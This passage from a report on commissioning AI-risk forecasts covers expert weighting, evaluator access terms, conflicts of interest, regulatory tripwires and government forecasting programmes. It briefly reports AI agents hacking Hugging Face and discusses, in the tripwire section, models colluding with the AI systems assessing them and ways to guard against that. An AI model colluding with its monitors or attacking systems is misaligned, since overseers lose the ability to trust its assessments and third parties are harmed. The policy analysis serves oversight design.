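The calibration score penalizes extra misses heavily. Suppose that on 20 questions the truth falls outside expert A's range 4 times and outside expert B's 8 times. Suppose also that each expert's misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and that the other true answers fall evenly above and below the expert's middle value. A's score is about 0.62 and B's is about 0.006. If their ranges are equally informative and both experts pass the cut-off, A gets about 100 times B's weight. If A then puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and B puts it at 20%, B's four extra misses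 reduce the combined estimate to 1.2%, compared with 10.5% with equal weights.

Performance weights nearly always look good on the questions that produced them, so they need to be tested on other questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,500 times if the methods were equally good. They won because they produced narrower ranges, even though the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated.

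In 2008, Robert Clemen tested performance weights by leaving out one test question at a time and calculating the weights from the others. They beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least 9 about one time in five. Cooke replied that the test is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question on which an expert did well lowers that expert's weight when predicting that question. Colson and Cooke's later result is stronger, but their measure rewards narrow ranges as well as calibration. A client mainly worried about a disaster outside the range may prefer equal weights.

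Suitable test questions exist for some parts of AI risk. A developer could ask panelists to predict the results of its unpublished safety tests. For cyber risk, an organizer could ask about insurers' losses in the last quarter, before the figures are published. For biological risk, it could ask about the results of laboratory trials like the one Active Site ran with novices. A panel would need at least 10 questions, and preferably 20 or more, drawn from several tests so that one new model's results don't determine most of the answers.

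Nobody has found questions that predict how accurately people will forecast loss of control over AI or extinction. Predicting a model's test scores is a different skill from judging whether people could contain it. Using performance weights here would give a few people most of the influence because of a skill that may be irrelevant. Equal weights are better until someone finds questions that predict accuracy on these risks.

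An organizer can also weight forecasters by how consistent their answers are, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports that earlier research found this can improve accuracy. Someone who gives a higher chance of catastrophe by 2030 than by 2050 has made a mistake whatever the true risk is. In a commission, though, the organizer can ask that person to correct the mistake instead of giving their forecasts less weight.

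### Reporting the spread and the reasons

If the panel is small, the client should publish every final estimate without names. "Five panelists gave 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with a mean of 5.3%" is much more informative than the mean alone. For a larger panel, the report can give the median, the mean and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

A panelist's uncertainty about their own estimate is different from disagreement between panelists. At the 2025 workshop, the organizers asked each panelist for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal superforecaster with all the available information. This gives a clear meaning to uncertainty about a probability, which is otherwise a puzzling idea. The organizers averaged the ends of these ranges and reported 11% to 61%. Averaging can hide disagreement. If one person's range is 0% to 10% and another's is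 50% to 60%, the average is 25% to 35%, which overlaps neither range.

The workshop's write-up lists the reasons for and against each outcome, with the number of people who gave each one. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than lead a project itself, while three thought national security might force it to lead. The counts show which arguments were common but not how much each one affected the estimates. A client should also ask each panelist which reason affected their estimate most, and what the estimate would be if that reason were wrong. If the panelist who said 20% would drop to 2% on learning that a certain safeguard worked, the client knows to test that safeguard next.

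For chances below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering frequencies, such as 5 in 1,000, because percentages that small need decimals. It warns against comparing figures such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because some readers think the larger number means a higher chance. The five panelists' answers are easier to compare as 10, 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 in 10,000, with the percentages alongside.

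## Setting the terms of the commission

Suppose a developer publishes a panel's risk estimate of 0.3% and cites it as the reason for not buying a $200 million safeguard, which breaks even at a risk of 0.4%. Readers can't judge that decision unless they know who chose the panel, what evidence it saw, and whether the developer has withheld a higher estimate made by someone else. The contract settles most of this before anyone makes a forecast.

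### Who pays and who chooses

Suppose the risk is 1%, but estimates vary so much that each group has a 20% chance of putting it below 0.4%. A developer that hires one group will probably get a figure that supports buying the safeguard. If it quietly hires five groups whose errors are independent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one estimate will support not buying it. A developer can also compare groups without paying them, because many have already published their views. Anyone who wanted a low number for AI catastrophe would hire the XPT's superforecasters rather than Samotsvety.

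The temptation to choose forecasters who will give a convenient number is weaker when the developer wants the estimate only for its own planning, since it will bear some of the loss if the number is wrong. Even then, the managers who want to launch the model shouldn't choose the forecasters. If the developer plans to show the estimate to the public or a regulator, someone outside the company should choose them. A regulator could do it, though an agency that wants new powers may prefer a high estimate, and a ministry trying to attract AI companies may prefer a low one.

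A pooled fund would probably work better for public claims. Developers would commit money for several years, and trustees with no stake in those companies would choose the group and sign the contract. No single developer could then punish a group for a high estimate by withholding its next fee. A body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could start choosing groups sooner, but only for one company.

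Safety evaluators have the same problem. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" METR takes no fee from the developers it assesses and relies on donations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluators depend on donors from the effective altruism movement and have close ties to the industry. Forecasting groups that rely on grants are open to the same objection.

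Developers also have leverage over evaluators who take no fee, because they control access. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both stood by their findings but said their judgement calls in drafting the report were shaped by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Forecasters are less exposed to this pressure because they can do much of their work from public material. Their main vulnerability is their wish to be hired again, so the client should fix the fee in advance and pay it whatever the estimate turns out to be.

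Long relationships can also make a reviewer more lenient. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office has pressed a banking regulator over its lack of rules for rotating the people who oversee each bank. A client that buys forecasts every year could replace part of the panel each time and keep the rest so that the estimates remain comparable.

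### What the panel may see

Unpublished evidence is most valuable when it could move the estimate past the point where a safeguard becomes, or stops being, worth its cost. Suppose a panel thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's existing protections are strong, which would make the risk of a major loss 0.25%, and a 20% chance that they are weak, which would make it 4%. The panel's estimate from public information is therefore 1%, high enough to justify buying an extra safeguard. If the developer's private tests show that the protections are strong, the estimate drops to 0.25% and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost. The same tests would hardly change the estimate of a panel whose main doubt was whether anyone would attempt an attack.

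Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much a private version can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. A forecaster estimating whether the speedup would soon pass 2 could have answered quite differently depending on which version they read.

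A client can measure how much access to confidential material changes a forecast by asking for two estimates. The panel forecasts from public material, reads the confidential material, and then forecasts again. Publishing both figures gives outsiders a first estimate that they can check against the same public evidence, and shows how far the confidential evidence moved it. The developer may dislike this, since everyone could infer from a jump from 1% to 4% that the private tests went badly. Before the panel starts, the developer should therefore agree to publish both estimates.

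Forecasters mostly need context, such as plans for the launch and safeguards, records of past incidents, summaries of unpublished tests, and conversations with staff. They rarely have much use for source code or a desk in the developer's office. An evaluator such as METR could check the technical evidence and write the panel a briefing.

A developer could mislead a panel by showing it only reassuring documents, so the contract should let panelists request other documents and report any refusals. It should also let them interview staff in private and protect those staff from reprisals. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. Such a dispute may make other employees reluctant to talk.

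### What evaluators obtained in late 2026

Safety evaluators have recently negotiated many of these points. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports.

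Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms METR obtained. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares the four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
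| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
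| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic has declined to hold a veto over what some of its evaluators publish. But SecureBio, which is reviewing the Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

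Critics think OpenAI's terms fall far short of its promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors in many cases and sets different terms for each organization. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

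Gyges (2026) criticized the Anthropic arrangement before its terms came out, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection applies to any voluntary arrangement, and only a law or a contract with a long fixed term would answer it.

OpenAI's narrow scopes are the worst part to copy in a forecasting contract. A forecaster estimating the chance of a costly attack needs to know who will buy the model, whereas a team studying one training run can do excellent work without that information. Reuters also reports talks about barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working inside another at the same time. That protects trade secrets, but it would be a poor rule for forecasters, who learn a lot by comparing companies and are in short supply.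 Letting them read sensitive files in a secure room and leave without copies would protect the secrets while restricting their work less.

Some of the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are worth copying. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

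### What the client may keep secret

Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion they can't check, as in METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That report came from an earlier project, separate from the new arrangement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that revealing what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

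This is a fair reason to withhold technical evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding a probability. Knowing that a panel puts the chance of a major cyberattack at 2% doesn't help a rival build a better model. A forecasting contract should therefore let the client redact documents and dangerous details, such as a route to making a virus, but not the estimates, how much panelists differed, or the general subject of each question.

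Some clients want the work kept secret. The Forecasting Research Institute's work for AI companies and national security officials, for example, is largely confidential. A client may share plans under confidentiality that it would otherwise keep from forecasters, but outsiders then can't check whether the work influenced a decision or whether the client suppressed an unwelcome estimate. A compromise is to announce that the commission exists, give the full report to a regulator or board committee, and publish the figures after a year.

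### Registering the questions

Publishing every estimate doesn't help if the client can quietly drop questions. Before the first forecast, the client should give an outside body a record of the questions, their resolution criteria, the panel list and the method for combining answers. Otherwise, a developer could ask twenty questions and publish the five with the lowest answers, or switch from the mean to the median after seeing that the median falls below its break-even point.

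If the questions are secret, the client can register a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so once the client releases the file, anyone can check that it's the original. The file should include some random text so that the published hash doesn't let anyone confirm a guess at the questions. The outside body should also count each client's entries, because a client could register five commissions and later reveal only the most flattering one.

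### Jobs, shares and bets

Conflict-of-interest rules often miss important ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, has a standard with a checklist item on whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. Someone who was discussing a job at Anthropic took part in METR's assessment of the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman found the case through METR's own disclosures. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

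Links to competitors matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman describes a useful rule at two American heart associations, where panelists may discuss but not vote on a recommendation that affects a company they have ties to or its competitor. A forecasting panel could let someone with such a tie explain the facts but exclude their forecast from the combined estimate. Forecasting groups also have these ties. For example, FRI co-founder Page Hedley has worked as a policy and ethics adviser to OpenAI.

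Forecasters may also have a financial stake in the answer. Suppose a panelist owns 100,000 contracts on a prediction market, each of which pays $1 if a major cyberattack happens. If the panel's report moves the price from 10 to 14 cents, the panelist can sell for a $4,000 gain whether or not the attack happens. Panelists should disclose such bets and any shares in AI companies, and should not trade either between joining the panel and publication. These rules matter even more when panelists have seen private test results from a company that is preparing to go public, as Anthropic is.

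The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. A forecasting contract should say that this rule still allows bonuses for accuracy. A bonus based on the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe rather than for pleasing the client with a low estimate.

### Cost, time and public procurement

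Most of the cost is people's time. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 working hours. FRI's eight-week debate between sceptics and people worried about AI took about 1,200 hours, if its median participants were typical. At an illustrative $150 an hour, the debate would cost around $180,000, not counting the organizers' time, while a three-hour workshop with eleven people would cost about $5,000.

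Those sums are far smaller than the $37.5 million that an estimate could be worth to the developer in the earlier safeguard example. A permanent programme costs more. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026, including risk assessment.

A government buyer usually has to let suppliers compete, and a contest on price alone would favour whoever put the least work into each forecast. The buyer should require bidders to submit the full records described earlier and name the people who will do the work. A paid trial of 30 questions can help the buyer spot poor reasoning and missed deadlines, but it can't show which of two good teams is more accurate. With the variation assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores would be about 0.027, which is larger than a useful lead of 0.02.

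Speed is a bigger problem. Some of LEAP's forecasts were out of date before the survey closed, so an agency that spends six months buying one estimate may be asking the wrong question by the time it signs the contract. It could instead approve several groups in advance and order forecasts from them as needed. The contract should give the agency every panelist's individual forecasts, under pseudonyms if necessary, so that it can score them later and change supplier without losing the record. The contract should also mark from the start which parts are confidential, because freedom-of-information laws may require the agency to release the rest.

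### Minimum terms

| Term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the developer chooses the group if the estimate will support a public claim | The developer hires forecasters known for low numbers |
| The client registers every commission, question and method of combining answers before the first forecast | The client hides high estimates or changes the method to get a lower one |
| The client owes a fixed fee whatever the estimate, and any bonus depends only on accuracy | Forecasters shade their answers to please the client |
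| The panel forecasts both before and after seeing confidential evidence | Readers can't tell how much the secret evidence mattered |
| The report lists any documents and interviews that the client refused | The client shows the panel only reassuring evidence |
| The client can redact evidence but not the estimates or their spread | Confidentiality becomes a veto over bad news |
| A regulator or board committee receives the full report | Nobody with power over the decision sees what the client redacted |
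| Panelists disclose jobs, job offers, consulting, shares and bets from the past four years, and don't trade before publication | Panelists profit from the number they give |

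## Acting on the estimate and checking it afterwards

Suppose the panel reports a 0.6% chance of the $100 billion loss, which is above the 0.4% at which the $200 million safeguard pays for itself. The developer's managers might read the figure and decide as they please. Their safety review might require them to respond in writing. Or they might have agreed beforehand to buy the safeguard if the estimate exceeded 0.4%. Governments that ran forecasting programmes mostly left officials free to ignore the results, and officials usually ignored them.

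### From background reading to a trigger

Treating an estimate as background information doesn't commit anyone to act on it. That suits forecasts of catastrophe over decades, because no track record can show that such an estimate is accurate enough to settle a decision. But managers can then quote the estimate when it supports their plans and ignore it when it doesn't.

A safety review can make that harder by requiring a response. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 US national security professionals whether intelligence analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement, and 60% said yes. One opponent thought analysts would treat the rule as a formality. A developer could reduce that risk by asking reviewers for their own probability and the evidence behind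 any difference. A reviewer who writes "panel 0.6%, our view 0.2%, because unpublished tests found no working attack" has made a claim that others can check later. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want forecasts to supplement analysts' existing methods, such as scenario planning.

With a trigger, managers can't explain away an unwelcome number, but they also have to follow it when they know something the panel didn't. Triggers therefore work best when the event is near, its probability is well above 1%, and the response is easy to reverse. For example, a developer could agree to delay a launch by two weeks and repeat its tests if a panel gives more than a 20% chance that outsiders will bypass the model's safeguards within a month. Forecasters can have long track records on probabilities around 20%,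 and a false alarm would delay the launch by only two weeks.

### A tripwire for regulators

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes a much more powerful trigger. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's plans went ahead. If the headline figure passed a set level, the regulator would pause further development of frontier models and send in human auditors. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

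Many existing proposals tie safeguards to abilities that a model has already shown. Abaluck worries that those abilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a more dangerous change that nobody measured.

The phrase "if the developer's plans went ahead" is essential. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the developer releases it, and the regulator blocks anything above 2%. A forecaster asked only for the chance of a disaster would expect the regulator to block the release, and might answer 0.1%. The regulator would then allow the release. Asking for the risk if the model is released avoids this problem. Abaluck acknowledges that the estimate still doesn't show which measure would help most.

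Abaluck would test the systems against human forecasters before anyone relied on them. He would first check whether inside information lets them beat public forecasts of, for example, release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They would then have to predict warning signs of catastrophe, such as how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, while a skilled human achieved a speedup of about four times. Finally, the systems would have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions. Until they matched superforecasters, the regulator would also collect human forecasts, though less often.

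In June, Abaluck judged that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. In FRI's July results, several systems roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. But that comparison didn't test forecasts of disasters or the use of developers' private files.

Abaluck's tests could validate the systems' short-range forecasts within a year or so, but not the disaster probability that triggers the pause, because disasters are too rare for scores to reveal even a tenfold error. The pause also makes scoring harder. If a forecast of a 5% chance of disaster after a release stops that release, nobody can score the forecast. The systems' record on disasters would then consist almost entirely of forecasts low enough to allow a release.

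#### False alarms

Suppose the regulator sets the trigger at 2%, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of the true risk. One model has a true risk of 0.5% and another 6%. The table shows how often the regulator would make each mistake, assuming errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and independent between groups.

| Rule for pausing | Pauses the 0.5% model | Fails to pause the 6% model |
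|---|---|---|
| One group's estimate is above 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Both of two groups are above 2% | 1% | 29% |
| Either of two groups is above 2% | 20% | 3% |

If five in every 100 new models carry the 6% risk and the rest carry the 0.5% risk, a regulator using one group would pause about ten of the safer models and four of the dangerous ones. The rule could be worth having even though most of the pauses would be false alarms. Suppose each pause costs $1 billion, a disaster costs $100 billion, and the audit removes the danger. The fourteen pauses would cost $14 billion and prevent an expected loss of about $29 billion. If each pause cost $5 billion, the total would be $70 billion, far more than the loss prevented.

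Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. That threshold is too high to guide most decisions, since far smaller risks can justify expensive safeguards.

#### Gaming

Most obviously, a developer could evade the tripwire by hiding files from the forecasting systems. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and in some cases criminal charges. He also worries that a developer's models might collude with the systems assessing them. The regulator would therefore use systems from several makers, not tell developers which systems it uses, and run them on isolated computers that output only probabilities and sealed explanations.

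Sealing the explanations protects trade secrets, but it prevents the public from examining the reasons for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of an unjustified probability, and their objection would apply fully here.

A developer could also stay under the limit without hiding anything, even as its total risk exceeds it. Ten releases that each carry an independent 1% risk add up to a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster, yet none would reach a 2% trigger. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. Five independent disasters with a 1.5% chance each would then have a headline figure of 1.5%, although the chance of at least one is 7%. A regulator could address both problems by combining the risks and limiting each developer's total for the year.

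#### Two panels that differ tenfold

If one panel estimates 0.5% and another estimates 5%, their arithmetic mean of 2.75% triggers the pause, but their geometric mean of 1.6% doesn't. When the panels disagree like this, the choice of formula determines whether the pause happens, even if the formula was fixed in advance.

A graduated response would handle the disagreement better. If either panel's estimate went above 2%, the regulator would send in auditors and order tests on the points where the panels disagreed. It would pause development only if both estimates went above 2% or the tests went badly. The audits could catch some of the dangerous models that a rule requiring agreement would miss, and they would cost far less than a pause. On present evidence, forecasts like those in Abaluck's proposal could justify sending in auditors, but not an automatic pause.

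### What governments did with their forecasts

Four public programmes show how hard it is to get officials to use forecasts. The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their staff on a classified network. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting tournament for officials, diplomats, police officers and spies. INFER was a US platform open to the public, and FORPOL was a Czech project that made forecasts for ministries and other institutions.

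| Programme | Participation | Accuracy | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence market, 2010–2020 | 4,300 people, about 190,000 forecasts | Beat analysts' reports in a disputed comparison | Cited in an estimated 10 to 20 finished reports |
| Cosmic Bazaar, from April 2020 | 1,300 people and over 10,000 forecasts in its first year | Ranks users by accuracy, but public accounts focus on participation | Little public evidence |
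| INFER, including its time at RAND | 3,433 people, 200,901 forecasts | Its selected "Pros" beat its crowd in 2024 | Supported RAND research |
| FORPOL, October 2022 to March 2023 | An average of 72 forecasters, 54 questions | Many questions too long-range to score quickly | A handful of 16 institutions acted |

The intelligence market was cited roughly once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought running a finished system wasn't a research agency's job. The market's funding ended in 2020.

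When Samotin and colleagues asked how such projects could last, 60% of the officials gave answers related to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts. Decision-makers' lack of interest came up in 56% of responses, and 48% of the officials said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. An answer could count under several headings. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% distrust of unfamiliar methods. One official thought middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Many said the market needed a senior "champion" who would ask to see its forecasts.

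These interviews are useful but probably biased in favor of forecasting. The researchers found people largely through earlier forecasting projects and their own contacts. Their main question was how to get new crowd-forecasting projects past the research stage, which assumes that the projects deserve to get past it. One official objected more basically that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. If so, officials were right to ignore many of the forecasts. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), similarly criticizes the organizers of the IARPA tournaments for choosing questions that were easy to write and resolve at the expense of relevance to policy.

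Cosmic Bazaar drew people from 41 government departments and several allied countries, but only about 200 forecast regularly each month, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). It had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. Asking two separate crowds the same question is an easy way to see where they disagree, though agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

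INFER began as Foretell, the competition that Samotsvety won. It moved from Georgetown University to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) lists work on Russian disinformation in Germany, Chinese chipmaking tools and security in Africa. Much of the overview describes what researchers hoped to do with the forecasts, and it doesn't name a government decision that a forecast changed. According to the initiative's online archive, 298 of its 409 questions received scores. The programme has since closed, which is one more reason for clients to keep their own copy of every forecast.

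Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* has the best evidence that partners used the forecasts, perhaps because the project's organizers asked each institution what it needed before writing any questions. It reports that partners acted on forecasts about debt relief and about unlikely outcomes for the European economy. Other partners said they had used the results, but the organizers saw no evidence of it. Only about a quarter of promising partners stayed to the end, and weekly participation fell from about 160 forecasters to 40 in six months.

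Czech Priorities had an earlier success when Russia invaded Ukraine. Widely quoted estimates predicted that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of 2022. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' work to build scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000, and more than 430,000 came. Several ministries used the study to plan housing, schooling and jobs. This is the organization's own account, and nobody knows what the ministries would have planned without the forecast, but it does link an accurate forecast to a particular use. Officials already had a reason to read the study, whereas partners who picked a topic because it seemed generally useful rarely did anything with the result.

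### The dispute over whether forecasts change decisions

In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the betting site Manifold for about a year, argued that donors linked to effective altruism should stop funding forecasting. By his estimate, they had spent nearly $100 million on it without demonstrably improving any decisions. He contrasted this with other causes, which had freed hens from cages or saved lives from malaria. He thought forecasting had survived because people in the movement enjoyed it.

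Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was already winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to a February 2026 notice on the funder's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools. Coefficient Giving still supports some forecasting through other programmes and says it uses forecasts in its own grantmaking.

Abramovitch's forecasting record gives him a reason to want forecasting to look useful, so his criticism goes partly against his interest. But he also makes grants and gives much of his free time to animal welfare, which competes for some of the same donors' money. His argument rests on a lack of evidence that forecasts had an effect. That lack is a serious problem for organizations that have had years to collect evidence, but it doesn't prove that their forecasts had no effect, because much of their work is confidential.

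FRI's chief executive replied by pointing to the benchmark grants, the confidential work for companies and governments, and citations in policy reports. The grants are the strongest example because outsiders can trace them. Citations show that people noticed a forecast, but not that they acted on it. Outsiders can't give the confidential work much weight, and the funders who have seen it have some incentive to conclude that work they paid for succeeded.

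The chief executive depends on such funding too, but admitted that the field's impact was far below what FRI had hoped, and that matching policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs was still difficult. Those admissions are more credible than the claims of success because they go against the chief executive's interest. One reader added that if superforecasters underestimate AI risk, their influence may have made companies' safety frameworks worse.

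Adam Siegel has sold forecasting software since 2006, and his companies, Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, had worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. He said clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He said leaders sometimes didn't use the results because doing so would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up control.

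Siegel's account draws on long experience and fits what the US officials said. But he classified the cancellations himself, and his explanation is convenient for a seller because it doesn't fault the product. Clients who never used the forecasts had little reason to check their accuracy, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of quality. Cultivate Labs also built and ran INFER's platform, and it now sells forecasts as part of a broader analysis, which is the remedy Siegel recommends.

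In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) agrees that prediction markets have struggled to connect with real decisions. He runs Sentinel, so he too would benefit if forecasting had a better reputation, though he wrote just after learning that the funder wouldn't renew a grant connected with his newsletter.

These accounts make it likely that most forecasts changed nothing, and that inaccuracy was seldom the main reason. They don't show that the money was wasted. In the safeguard example, one estimate was worth up to $37.5 million to the developer, so three decisions of that size would repay the whole $100 million. A few well-documented cases would therefore be enough to defend forecasting, but the public examples don't record what the organization would have done without the forecast.

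### Recording the decision

A client can create that record with little effort. Before seeing the estimate, each decision-maker should write down their own probability, what they would do today, and what figure would change their mind. Suppose they write "1%, buy the safeguard, would drop it below 0.4%". If the panel then estimates 0.3% and they drop the safeguard, the estimate probably changed the decision. If they buy it anyway, they should record why.

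The client should then meet the panel within a week or two. Czech Priorities found such meetings very important for clearing up misunderstandings and agreeing on next steps, and sometimes drafted the emails officials would use to pass on the results. One named manager should be responsible for the decision and the record, since the US market failed partly because no office had the job of using it.

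A year without a disaster is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right, because such a year was likely whether the true chance of a disaster was 0.3% or 3%. The client should judge the decision by what the people making it knew and wrote down at the time.

### Scoring some questions and asking others again

Every commission should include some questions that resolve within a year. The client should score them every three months, using the same checks it applied to the team's original record, and keep a separate score for questions on AI.

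The Forecasting Research Institute is doing something similar over a longer period with the XPT. As questions resolve up to 2030, it will check whether the most accurate forecasters in the short run are also the most accurate over several years. On one question, superforecasters and experts both expected that by 2030 there would be about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. A client can keep its own forecasts open in the same way, at little cost.

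The commissioner should ask the panel questions about distant or very unlikely events again at intervals, instead of trying to score the answers. Twice a year is a reasonable default, with an extra round when a developer releases a much stronger model or a condition in one of the questions comes true. Most of the panelists should be the same from round to round, and each should give a reason for any change to their estimate.

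The client can check whether a panel's revisions make sense. Suppose the panel gives a 4% chance of a large cyberattack within two years and expects the risk to stay constant. If a year passes without an attack, the chance for the remaining year should be about 2%. If the panel still says 4%, it has roughly doubled its estimate of the yearly risk and should be able to explain what it learned.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are another warning sign. If a panel's expected date for some AI ability is equally likely to move earlier or later at each revision, the chance of six moves in a row towards an earlier date is only 1 in 64. A panel that shows this pattern is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence, and the client should ask the panel what further change it already expects.

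### When to stop relying on the team

Before any results arrive, the client should decide what would lead it to end the arrangement. Otherwise, it will be tempted to excuse a team it likes and dismiss one that gave it bad news.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 6 of 40 independent events that the team put at 5% happen | Stop relying on its low probabilities until it explains the error |
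| The team does worse than a simple trend by more than two standard errors | Replace it on that subject |
| Eight independent AI results all fall above its median forecasts | Require a different method before buying again |
| The team hides a conflict of interest or withholds individual forecasts | End the contract |
| No estimate in a year could have changed a decision | Choose different questions or stop buying |
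| Managers ignore an agreed trigger without giving a reason | Stop buying until someone with authority commits to using the results |

A good team can fail the first test through bad luck. Even if its 5% forecasts are calibrated, there is about a 1 in 70 chance that six or more of the 40 events will happen. The client should therefore read the reasons the team gave when it made the forecasts before replacing it. A team that overlooked an obvious precedent in all six cases may repeat the mistake, while one that identified the main danger each time but judged it unlikely may deserve another 40 questions.
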